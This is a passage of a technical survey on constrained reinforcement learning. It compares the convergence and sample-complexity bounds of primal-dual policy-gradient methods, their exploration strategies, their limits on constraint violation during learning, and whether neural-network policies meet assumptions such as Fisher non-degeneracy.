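Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the entropy term. Their method, C-PG, takes ordinary gradient steps and adds only (ω/2)λ² to the Lagrangian. With the best multiplier for each policy inserted, the objective becomes

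V_r − max(0, b − V_g)² / (2ω).

In the two-armed example, the maximum is at p = ½ + ω. For ω = 0.05, the utility is 0.45, almost the same as with both regularizers.

Without entropy, the proof needs another way to show that the policy improves. Montenegro and colleagues assume weak gradient domination, which means that for every multiplier in the allowed interval, the gradient's length (or a power of it) is at least α₁ times the gap to the best policy in the class, minus a constant β₁. A policy with a small gradient must then be nearly optimal. They also assume that the Lagrangian has a saddle point inside the policy class. The two-policy door class fails this condition because it has a duality gap.

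The first condition can fail under tabular softmax. On the two arms with λ below 1, the gradient with respect to x is p(1−p)(1−λ), while the gap is (1−p)(1−λ). The ratio of the gradient to the gap is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single α₁ works for all parameters. Lu and colleagues accordingly warn that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

Under Fisher non-degeneracy the condition holds, and the transfer error leaves an error floor of √ε_bias/(1−γ). (The printed α₁ inverts the ratio of the score bound to the smallest Fisher eigenvalue.) The theorem doesn't require ε_bias to be any particular power of ε, but the transfer error is that of the combined advantage for every λ in an interval that extends to 1/((1−γ)ω) for one constraint. With γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.1, λ can reach 100. Typical errors of 0.1 in the reward and utility advantages could then add up to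 10.1, which would put the floor at 101. If ω shrinks with ε, the error in the utility advantage must be of order ε² to keep the floor below ε.

C-PG takes 1/ε² steps with exact gradients and, up to a logarithmic factor, 1/ε⁶ samples with single-sample gradient estimates. If the gap is bounded by the squared gradient instead, the number of samples falls to 1/ε⁴. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relies on the same saddle-point and gradient domination assumptions.

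C-PG's bound on the violation is also stronger in one respect, because it limits the expected value of max(0, b − V_g), so slack in one run cannot cancel a violation in another. The bounds for RPG-PD with function approximation and for PDR-ANPG limit the expected value of b − V_g, which allows such cancellation.

### Comparing the tolerances

The last two methods apply to log-linear policies. Lu and colleagues extend single-step dual descent by fitting Q on a fixed set of state-action pairs chosen from the features alone. For d features, at most d(d+1)/2 pairs are enough, and the fit's error at any state-action pair is at most of order √d · ε_bias, plus an optimization error. With d = 60, that is at most 1,830 pairs and a factor of about 8. The set does not depend on the policy, so the analysis needs no transfer error or relative condition number, but ε_bias must bound the largest approximation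 error over all states and actions.

The augmented Lagrangian method first computes an improved policy, ignoring the policy class, then fits a log-linear policy to it by minimizing the cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues require this cross-entropy to be at most ε_bias. Taken literally, this is impossible whenever the target policy is random, because the cross-entropy includes the target's own entropy. For p = 0.5 on the two arms, it is at least log 2, or 0.69. Their remark that ε_bias is zero for tabular policies suggests that they mean only the KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy. The corollary also gives the condition as 1/ε¹⁶, but the later dual descent paper gives it as ε¹⁶, which is the only reading that makes sense.

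The table gives the costs and tolerances without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policies | Cost for error ε | Limit on ε_bias | At ε = 0.1 | What ε_bias measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ policy updates | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Mean squared error in Q on the optimal policy's states |
| C-PG, Montenegro and colleagues | General, Fisher non-degenerate | 1/ε² exact gradients or 1/ε⁶ samples | None stated, but leaves an error floor | – | Mean squared error in the combined advantage |
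| PDR-ANPG, Mondal and Aggarwal | General, Fisher non-degenerate | 1/ε⁴ samples | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Mean squared error in the combined advantage, divided by 1−γ before squaring |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | Cross-entropy, presumably only the KL part |
| Single-step dual descent, Lu and colleagues | Log-linear | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Largest error in Q over all states and actions |

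The powers of ε cannot be compared directly because some limits apply to the squared error and others to the error itself. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴, so at ε = 0.1 RPG-PD and single-step dual descent require the same numerical accuracy, although dual descent requires it everywhere and RPG-PD only on average over the states of the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues' claim to a weaker requirement therefore depends largely on leaving the error unsquared, although their method does avoid the coverage terms. PDR-ANPG tolerates a typical error of 10⁻³, the loosest of the stated limits, but it needs Fisher non-degeneracy, which log-linear policies do not satisfy in general.

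For the augmented Lagrangian method, a KL divergence of 10⁻¹⁶ requires action probabilities to match to about one part in 10⁸. Single-precision arithmetic, common in machine learning, cannot represent a probability near 0.5 that precisely. In an experiment with 60 features, the method still converged reliably to the optimal policy, while log-linear RPG-PD and ReLOAD performed poorly. The ε¹⁶ condition is thus probably due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

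The reported complexities are not directly comparable either. Lu and colleagues list C-PG with 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations for general policies, but the original paper gives 1/ε⁶ as the sample count and 1/ε² as the count with exact gradients. Mondal and Aggarwal list 1/ε⁷ samples, which also differs from the original.

Methods can rank differently when compared by samples instead of gradient evaluations. Single-step dual descent for log-linear policies requires an optimization error of at most order ε⁸ in each least-squares fit. If Q is estimated from noisy rollouts and the excess error is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, each fit takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ rollouts. Over 1/ε^3.5 updates the total is 1/ε^11.5, far more than the 1/ε⁴ samples PDR-ANPG needs. An analysis that separates noise from bias might lower this figure considerably, since independent errors in successive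 fits partly cancel.

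## Exploration and data coverage in large state spaces

Most of the bounds so far assume that training episodes start in a wide range of states. For NPG-PD with function approximation, the user chooses a starting distribution ν₀, and κ is finite only if ν₀ covers the features that matter for the optimal policy. Several last-iterate results need a positive starting probability in every state. A robot that always starts from its charging station meets neither condition. It has to find the useful states by exploring, and none of the methods described above deliberately searches for them.

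### What a broad start hides

Suppose an agent must climb a chain of 20 steps. At each step, one action moves it up and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Only the top of the chain gives utility. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random reaches the top with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. With 40 steps, it reaches the top about once in a trillion episodes.

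Agarwal and colleagues measure this kind of difficulty with the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's share of time in a state to the probability that training starts there. The coefficient is infinite if training always starts at the bottom of the chain, and 2²⁰ if training starts from the states that random play visits. Starting from a uniformly random position removes this exponential factor and reduces the coefficient to 1, because the optimal policy also spends equal time at every position.

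The tabular theorem for NPG-PD contains no such coefficient because it assumes exact advantages in every state. With sampled advantages, every rollout from the bottom has zero utility until the first success. During that time the multiplier rises to its upper limit, but it multiplies an estimate of zero. If the dead end also paid a small reward, the policy would learn to go there, and success would become even less likely.

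The same problem can occur even when Fisher non-degeneracy holds, because the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix can be tiny. In the chain with γ = 0.95, one score difference per position and random play, it is about 10⁻⁸. By the formula for PD-ANPG, halving the bias of a single policy update would then take about 3 billion samples. The 1/ε² rate still holds, but its constant grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

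### Optimism in place of coverage

An optimistic agent adds a bonus to its value estimates wherever it has little data. In a finite table, the bonus for a state-action pair typically shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. If the agent knows that the chain is deterministic, it can assign every untried action the maximum value. Each failed episode then rules out one wrong action, so the agent reaches the top by episode 21.

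The bonus also changes the convergence proof. The proof for NPG-PD uses the absolute fitting error on the optimal policy's states, which is how κ enters the bound. An optimistic critic is designed to overestimate, so its value for a state-action pair is at least the immediate payoff plus its own average value at the next step. On the optimal policy's states, this excess enters the bound on the gap with a minus sign, so the proof can drop it. The remaining term is the overestimate of the current policy's value, which depends on the states that this policy visits, and their bonuses shrink with each visit. If the bonus at the nth visit is 1/√n, the bonuses add up to at most 2√K over K visits, so their average falls like 1/√K.

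A constrained problem needs an exploration bonus on both reward and utility. Optimism about utility keeps the optimal policy feasible in the estimated model, so the proof can use it as a comparator. But it also makes other policies look safer than they are, so the multiplier rises too late.

### The tabular benchmark

Work on exploration mostly uses episodes of fixed length H without discounting. Values then lie between 0 and H, which plays the role of 1/(1−γ). For finite tables in this setting, Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, need on the order of

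|S| |A| H³ / ε²

episodes to find a policy whose optimality gap and constraint violation are both at most ε. This matches the lower bound for problems without a constraint, so a constraint with a small tolerance costs nothing extra in the leading term. To remove the violation entirely, the count rises to |S||A|H⁵/(ξ²ε²), which also matches a lower bound. For the grid world with 84 state-action pairs, H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε = 1, the two counts are 84,000 and 8.4 million.

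The first count does not depend on the slack because the algorithm trains against a threshold lowered by ε/2, so any feasible policy has a slack of at least ε/2. The algorithm also re-estimates the transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits the number of models the proof must cover.

These counts leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. The bonus has a leading constant of about 51, and with a 5% failure probability its logarithmic factor is about 40. A state-action pair would need more than 100,000 visits at a given time step before its bonus fell below one standard deviation of the next step's value, which is impossible in 84,000 episodes. For the first count, the algorithm also solves on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ planning problems per episode, or 10,000 in this example. It outputs a mixture policy.

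### Linear constrained MDPs

A count proportional to |S| is useless when the state is a camera image. Linear constrained MDPs replace the number of states with the number of features. The assumption is that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · v_r and g(s, a) = φ(s, a) · v_g,

where the agent knows the d features φ but not μ, v_r or v_g. For any function V of the next state, its expected value is then φ(s, a) · Σ μ(s′)V(s′), which is linear in the same features. The Q-functions of every policy are therefore exactly linear, and the agent can estimate them by regression, working backwards from the last step.

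The bonus becomes

α √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all pairs visited so far. Suppose the agent has made 100 visits to pairs with features (1, 0). A state it has never seen, but whose features are also (1, 0), gets a bonus of only about 0.1α, while one with features (0, 1) gets the full α. The agent has to explore d directions instead of |S| states.

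The regression targets contain the estimated value of the next step, which comes from the same data, so the errors are not independent of the targets. The usual solution is to bound the error for every value function the algorithm could produce. This requires more samples when the class of these functions is larger, as measured by the number of functions needed to approximate all the others.

*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) shows how this conflicts with a common way of controlling the multiplier. Some primal-dual methods mix a little uniform randomness into the policy before each update, which helps to bound the multiplier. But each mixing step makes the policy's formula more complicated, and after n steps the logarithm of the class size grows like n²d². Mixing in all K episodes therefore makes the bound useless. The paper's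 algorithm mixes only at regular intervals and adds a term to the multiplier update that pulls the multiplier towards zero.

Over K episodes, the resulting total reward gap (the regret) and total constraint violation are of order K^(3/4), even if an adversary changes the reward in every episode. The average per episode is therefore of order K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. For fixed rewards, earlier algorithms for linear constrained MDPs achieve totals of order √K.

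### A guarantee for the final policy

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, combine optimism with the regularized updates of RPG-PD. Their analysis bounds the distance Φ to the regularized solution, using the same definition as before but with fixed-length episodes. For one constraint, and with C a constant,

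Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) Φ_k + η²C² + η(1 + λ_max) β_k + ηH ε_act.

The first two terms are the contraction already proved for RPG-PD. The critic error β_k bounds the error in the optimistic estimates of the current policy's values. The actor error ε_act accounts for the log-linear policy only approximating the ideal update. The same convergence argument works for any critic that is optimistic, close to the true values at the initial state and suitably bounded, so it does not have to be repeated for each function class.

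The method fits the actor using differences between actions. The entropy reward −τ log π(a | s) contains the logarithm of the softmax's normalizing constant, which is usually not linear in the features but cancels in the differences because it is the same for all actions in a state. The fit uses a fixed coreset of triplets, each with a state and two actions, whose feature differences span all the others. For d_a actor features, d_a triplets are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and fitting on them magnifies the approximation error by a factor of order √d_a. The agent does not have to visit these states, because it can evaluate the critic anywhere.

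However, optimism makes the actor's task harder. The optimistic critic is not linear in φ, even in a linear constrained MDP, because its bonus contains a square root and it clips values to the possible range. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the actor may need richer features. With an imperfect actor, the final error has a floor of order H^(5/3) ε_act^(1/3)/ξ^(1/3). For H = 10 and ξ = 1, lowering this floor to 1 requires ε_act of about 10⁻⁵. With 60 actor features, the critic's action differences must then be accurate to within about 10⁻⁶ in every state.

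If the actor is exact and the critic has d_c features, the method needs on the order of

d_c (d_c² + d_a) H¹⁶ / (ξ⁶ ε⁶)

episodes when it reuses all earlier data. The exponent of ε follows from the recursion. The critic errors over K episodes add up to about √K, and the step size is of order 1/(τK), so together they contribute about 1/(τ√K) to Φ. A value error of ε requires Φ to be of order ε². With τ of order ε, K must therefore be of order 1/ε⁶. If the method instead collects a fresh batch for every update, the count rises to 1/ε¹⁰.

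A 2024 analysis by Müller and colleagues gave 1/ε¹⁴ in the comparable tabular setting. Ignoring constants, the count at ε = 0.1 falls from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶. Most of the improvement comes from the upper limit on the multiplier. In the older proof, this limit grows as 1/ε and τ must be of order ε². Tran and colleagues show that the regularized multiplier stays strictly below a fixed limit. The regularized solution's violation is then exactly τλ_τ, as in the earlier analysis of RPG-PD, and τ can be of order ε. With the old limit, their analysis would give 1/ε¹², so the fixed limit accounts for six of the eight powers of 1/ε removed. The older analysis also bounds violations during training, while the new one covers only the final policy. Another tabular method from 2026, by Zuo and colleagues, also reaches 1/ε⁶.

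The new bound is still far above the benchmark. For the grid world with H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε = 1, it is about 6 × 10²¹ episodes, compared with 84,000 for the mixture policy of Liu, Li and Yang. Most of the difference comes from the factor H¹⁶.

Tran and colleagues extend the result to general function classes, with the same powers of H, ξ and ε. The eluder dimension replaces d_c in most places. Roughly, it counts how many times a new state-action pair can still surprise an agent that has fitted all previous ones. A second factor measures how finely one has to discretize the set of state-action pairs. The extension requires the class to contain the immediate payoff plus the expected next value for every bounded value function, including functions that never arise in training.

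In an experiment on a small linear constrained MDP, the regularized method oscillated much less over 15,000 updates than it did without regularization (τ = 0). This result supports regularization, but the experiment does not test the exploration rates.

### Learning the features

In a *low-rank* constrained MDP, the transitions have the same linear form, but the agent does not know the features. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that picks the features under which the observed transitions are most likely. It then computes bonuses from these features and plans with them.

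The algorithm needs some randomness in its data, because transitions from a single action reveal little about the others. In round k, it draws a state that its latest policy visits and takes three more steps from there, choosing a uniformly random action at each step with probability k^(−p). Optimistic planning brings the agent to distant states, and the random steps let it try other actions nearby. On the chain, this is far more effective than acting randomly from the bottom.

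For the policies that the algorithm returns, the total gap and total violation over K rounds are of order K^(1/2+p). Setting p = 0 gives the best rate, √K, but makes all the probing actions random. If the totals also include the random actions, they gain a term of order K^(1−p), and p = 1/4 balances the two terms at K^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds with p = 1/4, about 13% of the probing actions come from the random component.

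The bounds also contain a factor |A|d² and a cap on the bonus. Under the prescribed settings, this cap is at least of order √d, and the paper's comparison tables omit that factor. Zhou and colleagues assume that a finite class of candidate models contains the true one and that the likelihood and planning problems are both solved exactly. The total gap and violation do not include the roughly 1/(1−γ) environment steps needed to reach the starting state of each probe.

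### Restarting from visited states

A simulator that can return to any state it has already visited offers another way to explore. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) uses such a simulator and assumes q_π-realizability. This condition requires that, for every policy, the Q-functions of reward and utility be linear in known features up to an error of ω at every state-action pair. It does not directly restrict the transitions.

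Confident-NPG-CMDP maintains a core set of state-action pairs from which it runs rollouts. When a rollout reaches a pair whose features the core set does not cover, the algorithm adds that pair and can start later rollouts from it. With d-dimensional features, it adds only about d pairs, up to logarithmic factors. On the chain, the algorithm can reset the simulator to the highest position reached so far, so it never has to repeat the whole climb by chance.

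The method needs on the order of

d² / ( (1−γ)¹¹ ξ³ ε³ )

simulator queries. About 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² rollouts each would give 1/ε⁴. The algorithm saves a factor of 1/ε by reusing each batch for about 1/ε updates and reweighting the old rollouts by how likely the new policy is to produce them. A version with no violation replaces (1−γ)¹¹ξ³ with (1−γ)¹⁴ξ⁶. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and ε = 1, the counts are 10¹³ and 10¹⁶. Both versions return a mixture policy.

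The approximation error adds a term of order √d · ω/((1−γ)²ξ) to the gap and the violation. This term has no mismatch coefficient because the core set covers every direction the agent can encounter. In the same example, the term is about 316ω, so ω must be at most about 0.003 to keep it below 1. Tian and colleagues note that without restarts, the only sample-efficient algorithm they know of under this condition is for unconstrained problems and is computationally inefficient.

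### Comparing the assumptions

The table gives rates only in terms of ε and leaves out approximation errors. For methods whose guarantees bound a total over K rounds, it gives the corresponding average.

| Assumption | What must hold | How the agent finds new states | Samples for error ε | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite table, Liu, Li and Yang | Few enough states to count visits | Bonuses | 1/ε² episodes | Mixture |
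| Bounded transfer error, PD-ANPG | Accurate fit on the optimal policy's states | No search; relies on Fisher non-degeneracy | 1/ε² steps | Average |
| Linear constrained MDP, Tran and colleagues | Transitions, rewards and utilities linear in known features | Bonuses | 1/ε⁶ episodes | Final policy |
| Linear constrained MDP with changing rewards, Yu and colleagues | The same | Bonuses | 1/ε⁴ episodes | Average |
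| Low-rank constrained MDP, Zhou and colleagues | Transitions linear in unknown features from a finite class | Bonuses and random probes | 1/ε² rounds | Average of returned policies |
| q_π-realizability, Tian and colleagues | Values of every policy nearly linear in known features | Restarts from visited states | 1/ε³ queries | Mixture |

A linear constrained MDP always satisfies q_π-realizability with ω = 0. Exactly linear values also make the transfer error zero if the starting distribution has enough coverage. A bounded transfer error is thus the mildest condition on the function class, because it concerns only the policies that occur in training and the states that the optimal policy visits. However, it does not help the agent reach those states. On the chain, random play from the bottom fails even though a table represents every value exactly.

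Exact linearity of the transitions is a strong requirement. In a deterministic maze with a million cells, each reachable in one move from some cell, the transition matrix has rank one million, so the feature dimension d must be at least one million. q_π-realizability avoids this rank condition, but it has to hold for every policy, including those that react to irrelevant details. If a policy's actions depend on what a background television shows, its values can too, and the features must capture that dependence.

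Data can refute these assumptions but not confirm them. For a linear constrained MDP, one can regress a chosen function of the next state on φ and look for systematic errors, but infinitely many functions would remain untested. For q_π-realizability, one can compare fitted values with fresh rollouts, but only for the available policies. In the low-rank case, one can rank the candidate models by likelihood, but some model will rank first even if the true one is missing. Checking the transfer error requires states from the optimal policy, which the agent does not yet have.

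None of these results covers a neural network that learns its features from a class that doesn't contain the true model while acting in an environment it cannot reset. They all also assume a finite action set. Tran and colleagues leave continuous actions and neural actor-critic methods to future work.

### Violations during learning

A guarantee for the output policy does not limit constraint violations during learning. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but on a real robot, every exploratory episode that breaks the constraint can cause damage.

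Papers on online learning measure constraint violation during training in two ways. The soft violation is the average violation from the earlier theorems times the number of episodes, so slack in some episodes can still cancel shortfalls in others. The hard violation is the sum of the shortfalls alone. For the run that alternates between the two arms, the soft violation is zero over any even number of episodes, while the hard violation grows by 0.25 per episode on average.

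Liu, Li and Yang prove zero violation in the soft sense, which lets episodes that exceed the threshold offset episodes that miss it. With H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε = 1, their algorithm tightens the threshold by 0.05. The guarantee would allow a run that misses the threshold by 5 in each of the first 1,000 episodes and exceeds it by 0.05 in each of the next 100,000. The mixture of all these policies meets the constraint, even though each of the first 1,000 episodes violated it.

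To control hard violations, Zhou and colleagues use a second algorithm that subtracts the bonus and a further correction for statistical error from the estimated utility. If the result still reaches the threshold, the policy is feasible with high probability. The algorithm tries increasing multipliers until a policy passes this test or the multiplier reaches K^(1/4). For the returned policies, the total hard violation is of order √K and the total reward gap is of order K^(3/4). The proof also assumes a positive gap between the scores of the best action and the others.

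The test is of little use early on. Suppose utilities total at most 1, the threshold is 0.5, and there are four actions and 1,000 candidate models. With γ = 0.9, a 5% failure probability and uniformly random probes, the correction alone exceeds 0.5 for about the first 2,900 rounds, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. No policy can pass during that time, so the algorithm uses the policy with the largest multiplier, without a certificate. The random probes can also cause violations. When the bound includes the probes' effects, the best choice of p gives a total hard violation and reward gap of order K^(7/8).

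Avoiding violations from the first episode requires prior knowledge. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the methods with zero hard violation all start with a known safe action or policy that they can fall back on while collecting data. For linear constrained MDPs, one such method by Kitamura and colleagues has a regret bound of order √(d⁵H⁸K). A method by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't need a known safe action, and has bounds of order √(d³H⁴K) on both regret and hard violation. With d = H = 10, the safe method's regret bound is 1,000 times larger.

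## Which assumptions neural network policies satisfy

Ordinary neural network policies violate several assumptions of these theorems. Bounding the weights and actions restores some of these assumptions, but Fisher non-degeneracy still fails for almost every network with a trainable hidden layer.

Ding and colleagues' sample-based theorem for general smooth policies requires five conditions on the policy class. The log-probability must have a Lipschitz gradient, the score function must be bounded in length, the regression weights must have length at most W, the transfer error must be small, and the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix must stay above a positive constant. The table shows when three kinds of policy meet these conditions.

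| Assumption | Softmax network, ReLU units | Softmax network, tanh units | Gaussian policy, linear mean, fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth log-probability | Never for all parameters | If the weights stay bounded | Yes |
| Bounded score function | If the weights stay bounded | If the weights stay bounded | If actions and means stay bounded |
| Bounded regression weights | If the algorithm enforces it | If the algorithm enforces it | If ν₀ covers all feature directions |
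| Small transfer error | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Fisher non-degeneracy | Never | Fails at some parameter values | If ν₀ covers all feature directions |

A network with two weights is enough to show most of the difficulties. It chooses between two actions, and in a state with input s the log-odds of action 1 are

x = v · tanh(us),

where u is the incoming weight of the only hidden unit and v is its outgoing weight.

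### Smooth log-probabilities and bounded scores

At u = 0 this network plays both actions equally often for every v, but a small change in u affects the policy more when |v| is larger. The score function there has length |v|s/2, and the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to u is −v²s²/4. Neither is bounded over all parameters. If |v| can be as large as 10 and s = 1, the score function can have length 5 and the smoothness constant β must be at least 25. In deeper networks, the derivative for one layer contains the product of the weights in all later layers, so the constants can grow exponentially with depth. Log-linear policies avoid this because their features are fixed.

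The proof needs smoothness only between consecutive iterates, and Ding and colleagues assume the score bound only for policies that occur in training. A run with bounded weights therefore meets both conditions. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay bounded, and clipping them changes the policy step that the proof analyses.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z) and has a kink at z = 0. With ReLU in place of tanh, the derivative of x with respect to u jumps from 0 to vs as u crosses zero, so no finite β exists. The effect may be small in practice because the proof averages the smoothness inequality over the optimal policy's states. If the inputs are spread out, a step of size η₁ moves only a fraction of order η₁ of the states across a kink. The error in each of those states is also of order η₁, so the average error is of order η₁², like the usual curvature term. But if an important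 state sits at a kink and training repeatedly crosses that kink, the error per step is of order η₁ and does not vanish from the final bound.

Softplus, log(1 + e^{kz})/k, is a smooth replacement for ReLU. With k = 100 it differs from ReLU by at most 0.007, but its second derivative reaches 25, so a close approximation of ReLU still gives a large β.

For continuous actions, such as motor torques, a common choice is a Gaussian policy, which draws the action a from a normal distribution with mean μ_θ(s) and standard deviation σ. Its score function is

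∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) = (a − μ_θ(s)) ∇_θ μ_θ(s) / σ².

Under a Gaussian policy, the action a can be arbitrarily far from the mean μ, so the score function is unbounded even when μ is linear in the parameters. With a linear mean and fixed standard deviation σ, the log-probability is still smooth, because its second derivative does not contain a. With a neural network mean, the second derivative contains the term (a − μ)∇²μ/σ², which is unbounded. Training σ as well adds another unbounded term.

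*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) lists Gaussian policies with clipped actions among the classes for which both derivatives are bounded. The bound can still be large. If actions and means lie between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the norm of the score function can be 200 times that of the gradient of the mean. Clipping also gives the two extreme actions positive probability, so the algorithm's gradient estimates are biased unless it uses the score function of the clipped distribution.

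Continuous actions also affect the starting term of the convergence proof, the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the initial one. With finitely many actions and a uniform initial policy, this divergence is at most log|A|. If the optimal policy always picks one exact torque and the initial policy is Gaussian, it is infinite. Replacing the optimal policy with a slightly random one in the comparison can make it finite. For example, the divergence from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 to one with standard deviation 0.5 and the same mean is about 3.4.

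### Regression weights and transfer error

Fisher non-degeneracy would also limit the regression weights. The fitted advantages have mean square wᵀF(θ)w, which cannot exceed the mean square of the true advantages. Hence

‖w‖ ≤ (root mean square advantage) / √σ_F.

Without a lower bound on the eigenvalues, the weights can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the two-weight network's policy visits two states equally often, a corridor with s = 1 and a room with s = 2. As in the earlier example, action 1 has an advantage of 0.5 in the corridor and −0.5 in the room. At u = 1 and v = 0.01, an exact fit exists, but w has length about 581. The outgoing weight v is so small that only a huge change in u can make the policy behave differently in the two states.

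If the projection in NPG-PD limits w to length W = 10, the best fit in this example has a mean squared error of 0.238, hardly better than the 0.25 from predicting zero everywhere. Raising W to 600 would allow the exact fit but multiply the W² terms in the convergence bound by 3,600. The assumption of bounded weights is therefore easy to enforce, but enforcing it can increase the transfer error.

Many researchers expect large networks to have a small transfer error. Xu and colleagues state that it is known to remain very small for rich neural parametrizations, and Ni and Kamgarpour argue that it is smaller for richer log-linear or neural softmax classes. A richer class can reduce this error, as the extra room parameter did in the corridor example. But it can also increase the transfer error of a single fit, because least squares controls the error only where there are data.

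Adding a feature can improve the fit in states the current policy visits often and still raise the transfer error. Suppose there are three states, a corridor, a side passage and a room, where the advantage of action 1 over action 2 is 1, 1.2 and 1. The current policy plays both actions equally often and spends 90% of its time in the corridor, almost 10% in the passage and 0.001% in the room. The optimal policy spends nearly all its time in the room. With one feature that equals 1 everywhere, the transfer error is about 0.0001. Adding a second feature that equals 0 in the corridor, 1 in the passage and −10 in the room makes the fit in the passage almost perfect, but the fitted advantage in the room then has the wrong sign and the transfer error rises to about 1.

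The regression features of a network are the gradients of its outputs, which can be large in states the current policy rarely visits. Good coverage by ν₀ protects against this problem, but network size alone does not.

### Why the Fisher matrix is singular

Ding and colleagues start their sample-based algorithm at θ = 0, which suits log-linear policies. In a tanh network with all parameters at zero, each hidden unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have zero gradient. Its incoming weights also have zero gradient, because the outgoing weights are zero. Any output biases can still change, but the policy will never depend on the state. Natural gradients do not help, since the Fisher matrix is zero for every parameter except those biases.

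The same problem affects any single hidden unit. When a unit's outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights does not change the policy. The Fisher matrix then has zero eigenvalues, so no positive σ_F can bound its eigenvalues from below for all θ. This argument applies to every network with a trainable hidden layer, whatever its size or activation function.

The Fisher information matrix of a ReLU policy network is singular at every parameter value. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit contributes at least one direction in parameter space along which the policy does not change. A softmax output layer with one bias per action adds the same redundant direction as tabular softmax.

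When the state and action spaces are finite, the Fisher matrix is also singular if the network has more than |S|(|A| − 1) parameters. The score functions at each state average to zero over the policy's actions, so they span at most |A| − 1 dimensions, and the matrix has rank at most |S|(|A| − 1). This bound is 63 for the grid world with 21 states and 4 actions. A network with two inputs, 16 hidden units and four outputs has 116 parameters, including biases, so at least 53 eigenvalues are zero.

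This rank limit creates a conflict between two assumptions. To fit arbitrary advantages exactly, and so have no transfer error for any rewards, a policy class needs a Fisher matrix of rank 63, and therefore at least 63 parameters. Non-degeneracy allows at most 63, so only a class with exactly 63 parameters can satisfy both assumptions.

Eigenvalues that are exactly zero do little harm to the algorithms. The regression loops of NPG-PD and PD-ANPG start at w = 0, and each sample moves w along a score function, so w never has a component in a direction that leaves the policy unchanged in the sampled states. This suggests a weaker condition, *relaxed* Fisher non-degeneracy, which Ni and Kamgarpour use and which requires only the nonzero eigenvalues to be at least μ_F > 0.

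### Policies that approach determinism

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that even the relaxed condition fails for tabular softmax, log-linear and neural softmax policies as they approach determinism. For a log-linear policy, the Fisher matrix is the average covariance of the features under the policy's action probabilities. Scaling up θ makes the policy nearly deterministic, and the covariance shrinks exponentially, as p(1 − p) does with two arms. Lu and colleagues cite this result to support their statement that Fisher non-degeneracy does not hold for log-linear policies.

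The issue also arises in constrained problems, even though their solutions may be random. The linear program in the occupancy measure has one equation per state plus one constraint, so it has an optimal solution with at most |S| + 1 positive entries. If every state has positive starting probability, each state has at least one of these entries. At most one state can then have two actions with positive probability, and the policy is deterministic in all the others, which make up at least 20 of the 21 states in the grid world. A run that converges to such a policy must violate the assumption along the way. The two-armed problem is an exception because its only state is the one in which the optimal policy randomizes.

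To restore the condition, Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a compact set, which keeps the policy away from determinism. But with two actions and γ = 0.9, requiring each action to have probability at least 0.005 can lower the reward value by up to 1, according to the earlier bound on changes in the policy. The factor p(1 − p) can then be as small as 0.005, a fiftieth of its maximum.

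How much a small eigenvalue increases the number of samples needed depends on the method. Ni and Kamgarpour analyse LB-SGD, which maximizes V_r + η log(V_g − b) and has no separate multiplier. The logarithm falls without limit as V_g approaches the threshold b, so with high probability every policy during training meets the constraint. Their bound requires on the order of 1/(μ_F ε⁶) samples, but the remaining error contains a term ε/μ_F. Holding that term fixed makes the required number of samples proportional to 1/μ_F⁷, so it grows by a factor of about 8 × 10¹¹ when μ_F is 50 times smaller.

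For tabular and log-linear policies, a compact parameter set does work, because the same directions leave the policy unchanged at every parameter value. For networks with a trainable hidden layer it generally does not. In the two-state example with u = 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about

- 0.00007 at v = 0.1,
- 0.0000007 at v = 0.01,
- 0.19 at v = 0.

At v = 0 the matrix's rank drops by one, so the tiny eigenvalue becomes zero and the bound no longer applies to it. Near v = 0 the eigenvalue is positive but arbitrarily small, so no single μ_F works on a compact set that contains these parameters, even though both actions keep probabilities close to one half. For a single μ_F to work, the set would also have to exclude other parameters where the rank drops, such as those that give two hidden units identical incoming weights.

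### The claims that some neural policies qualify

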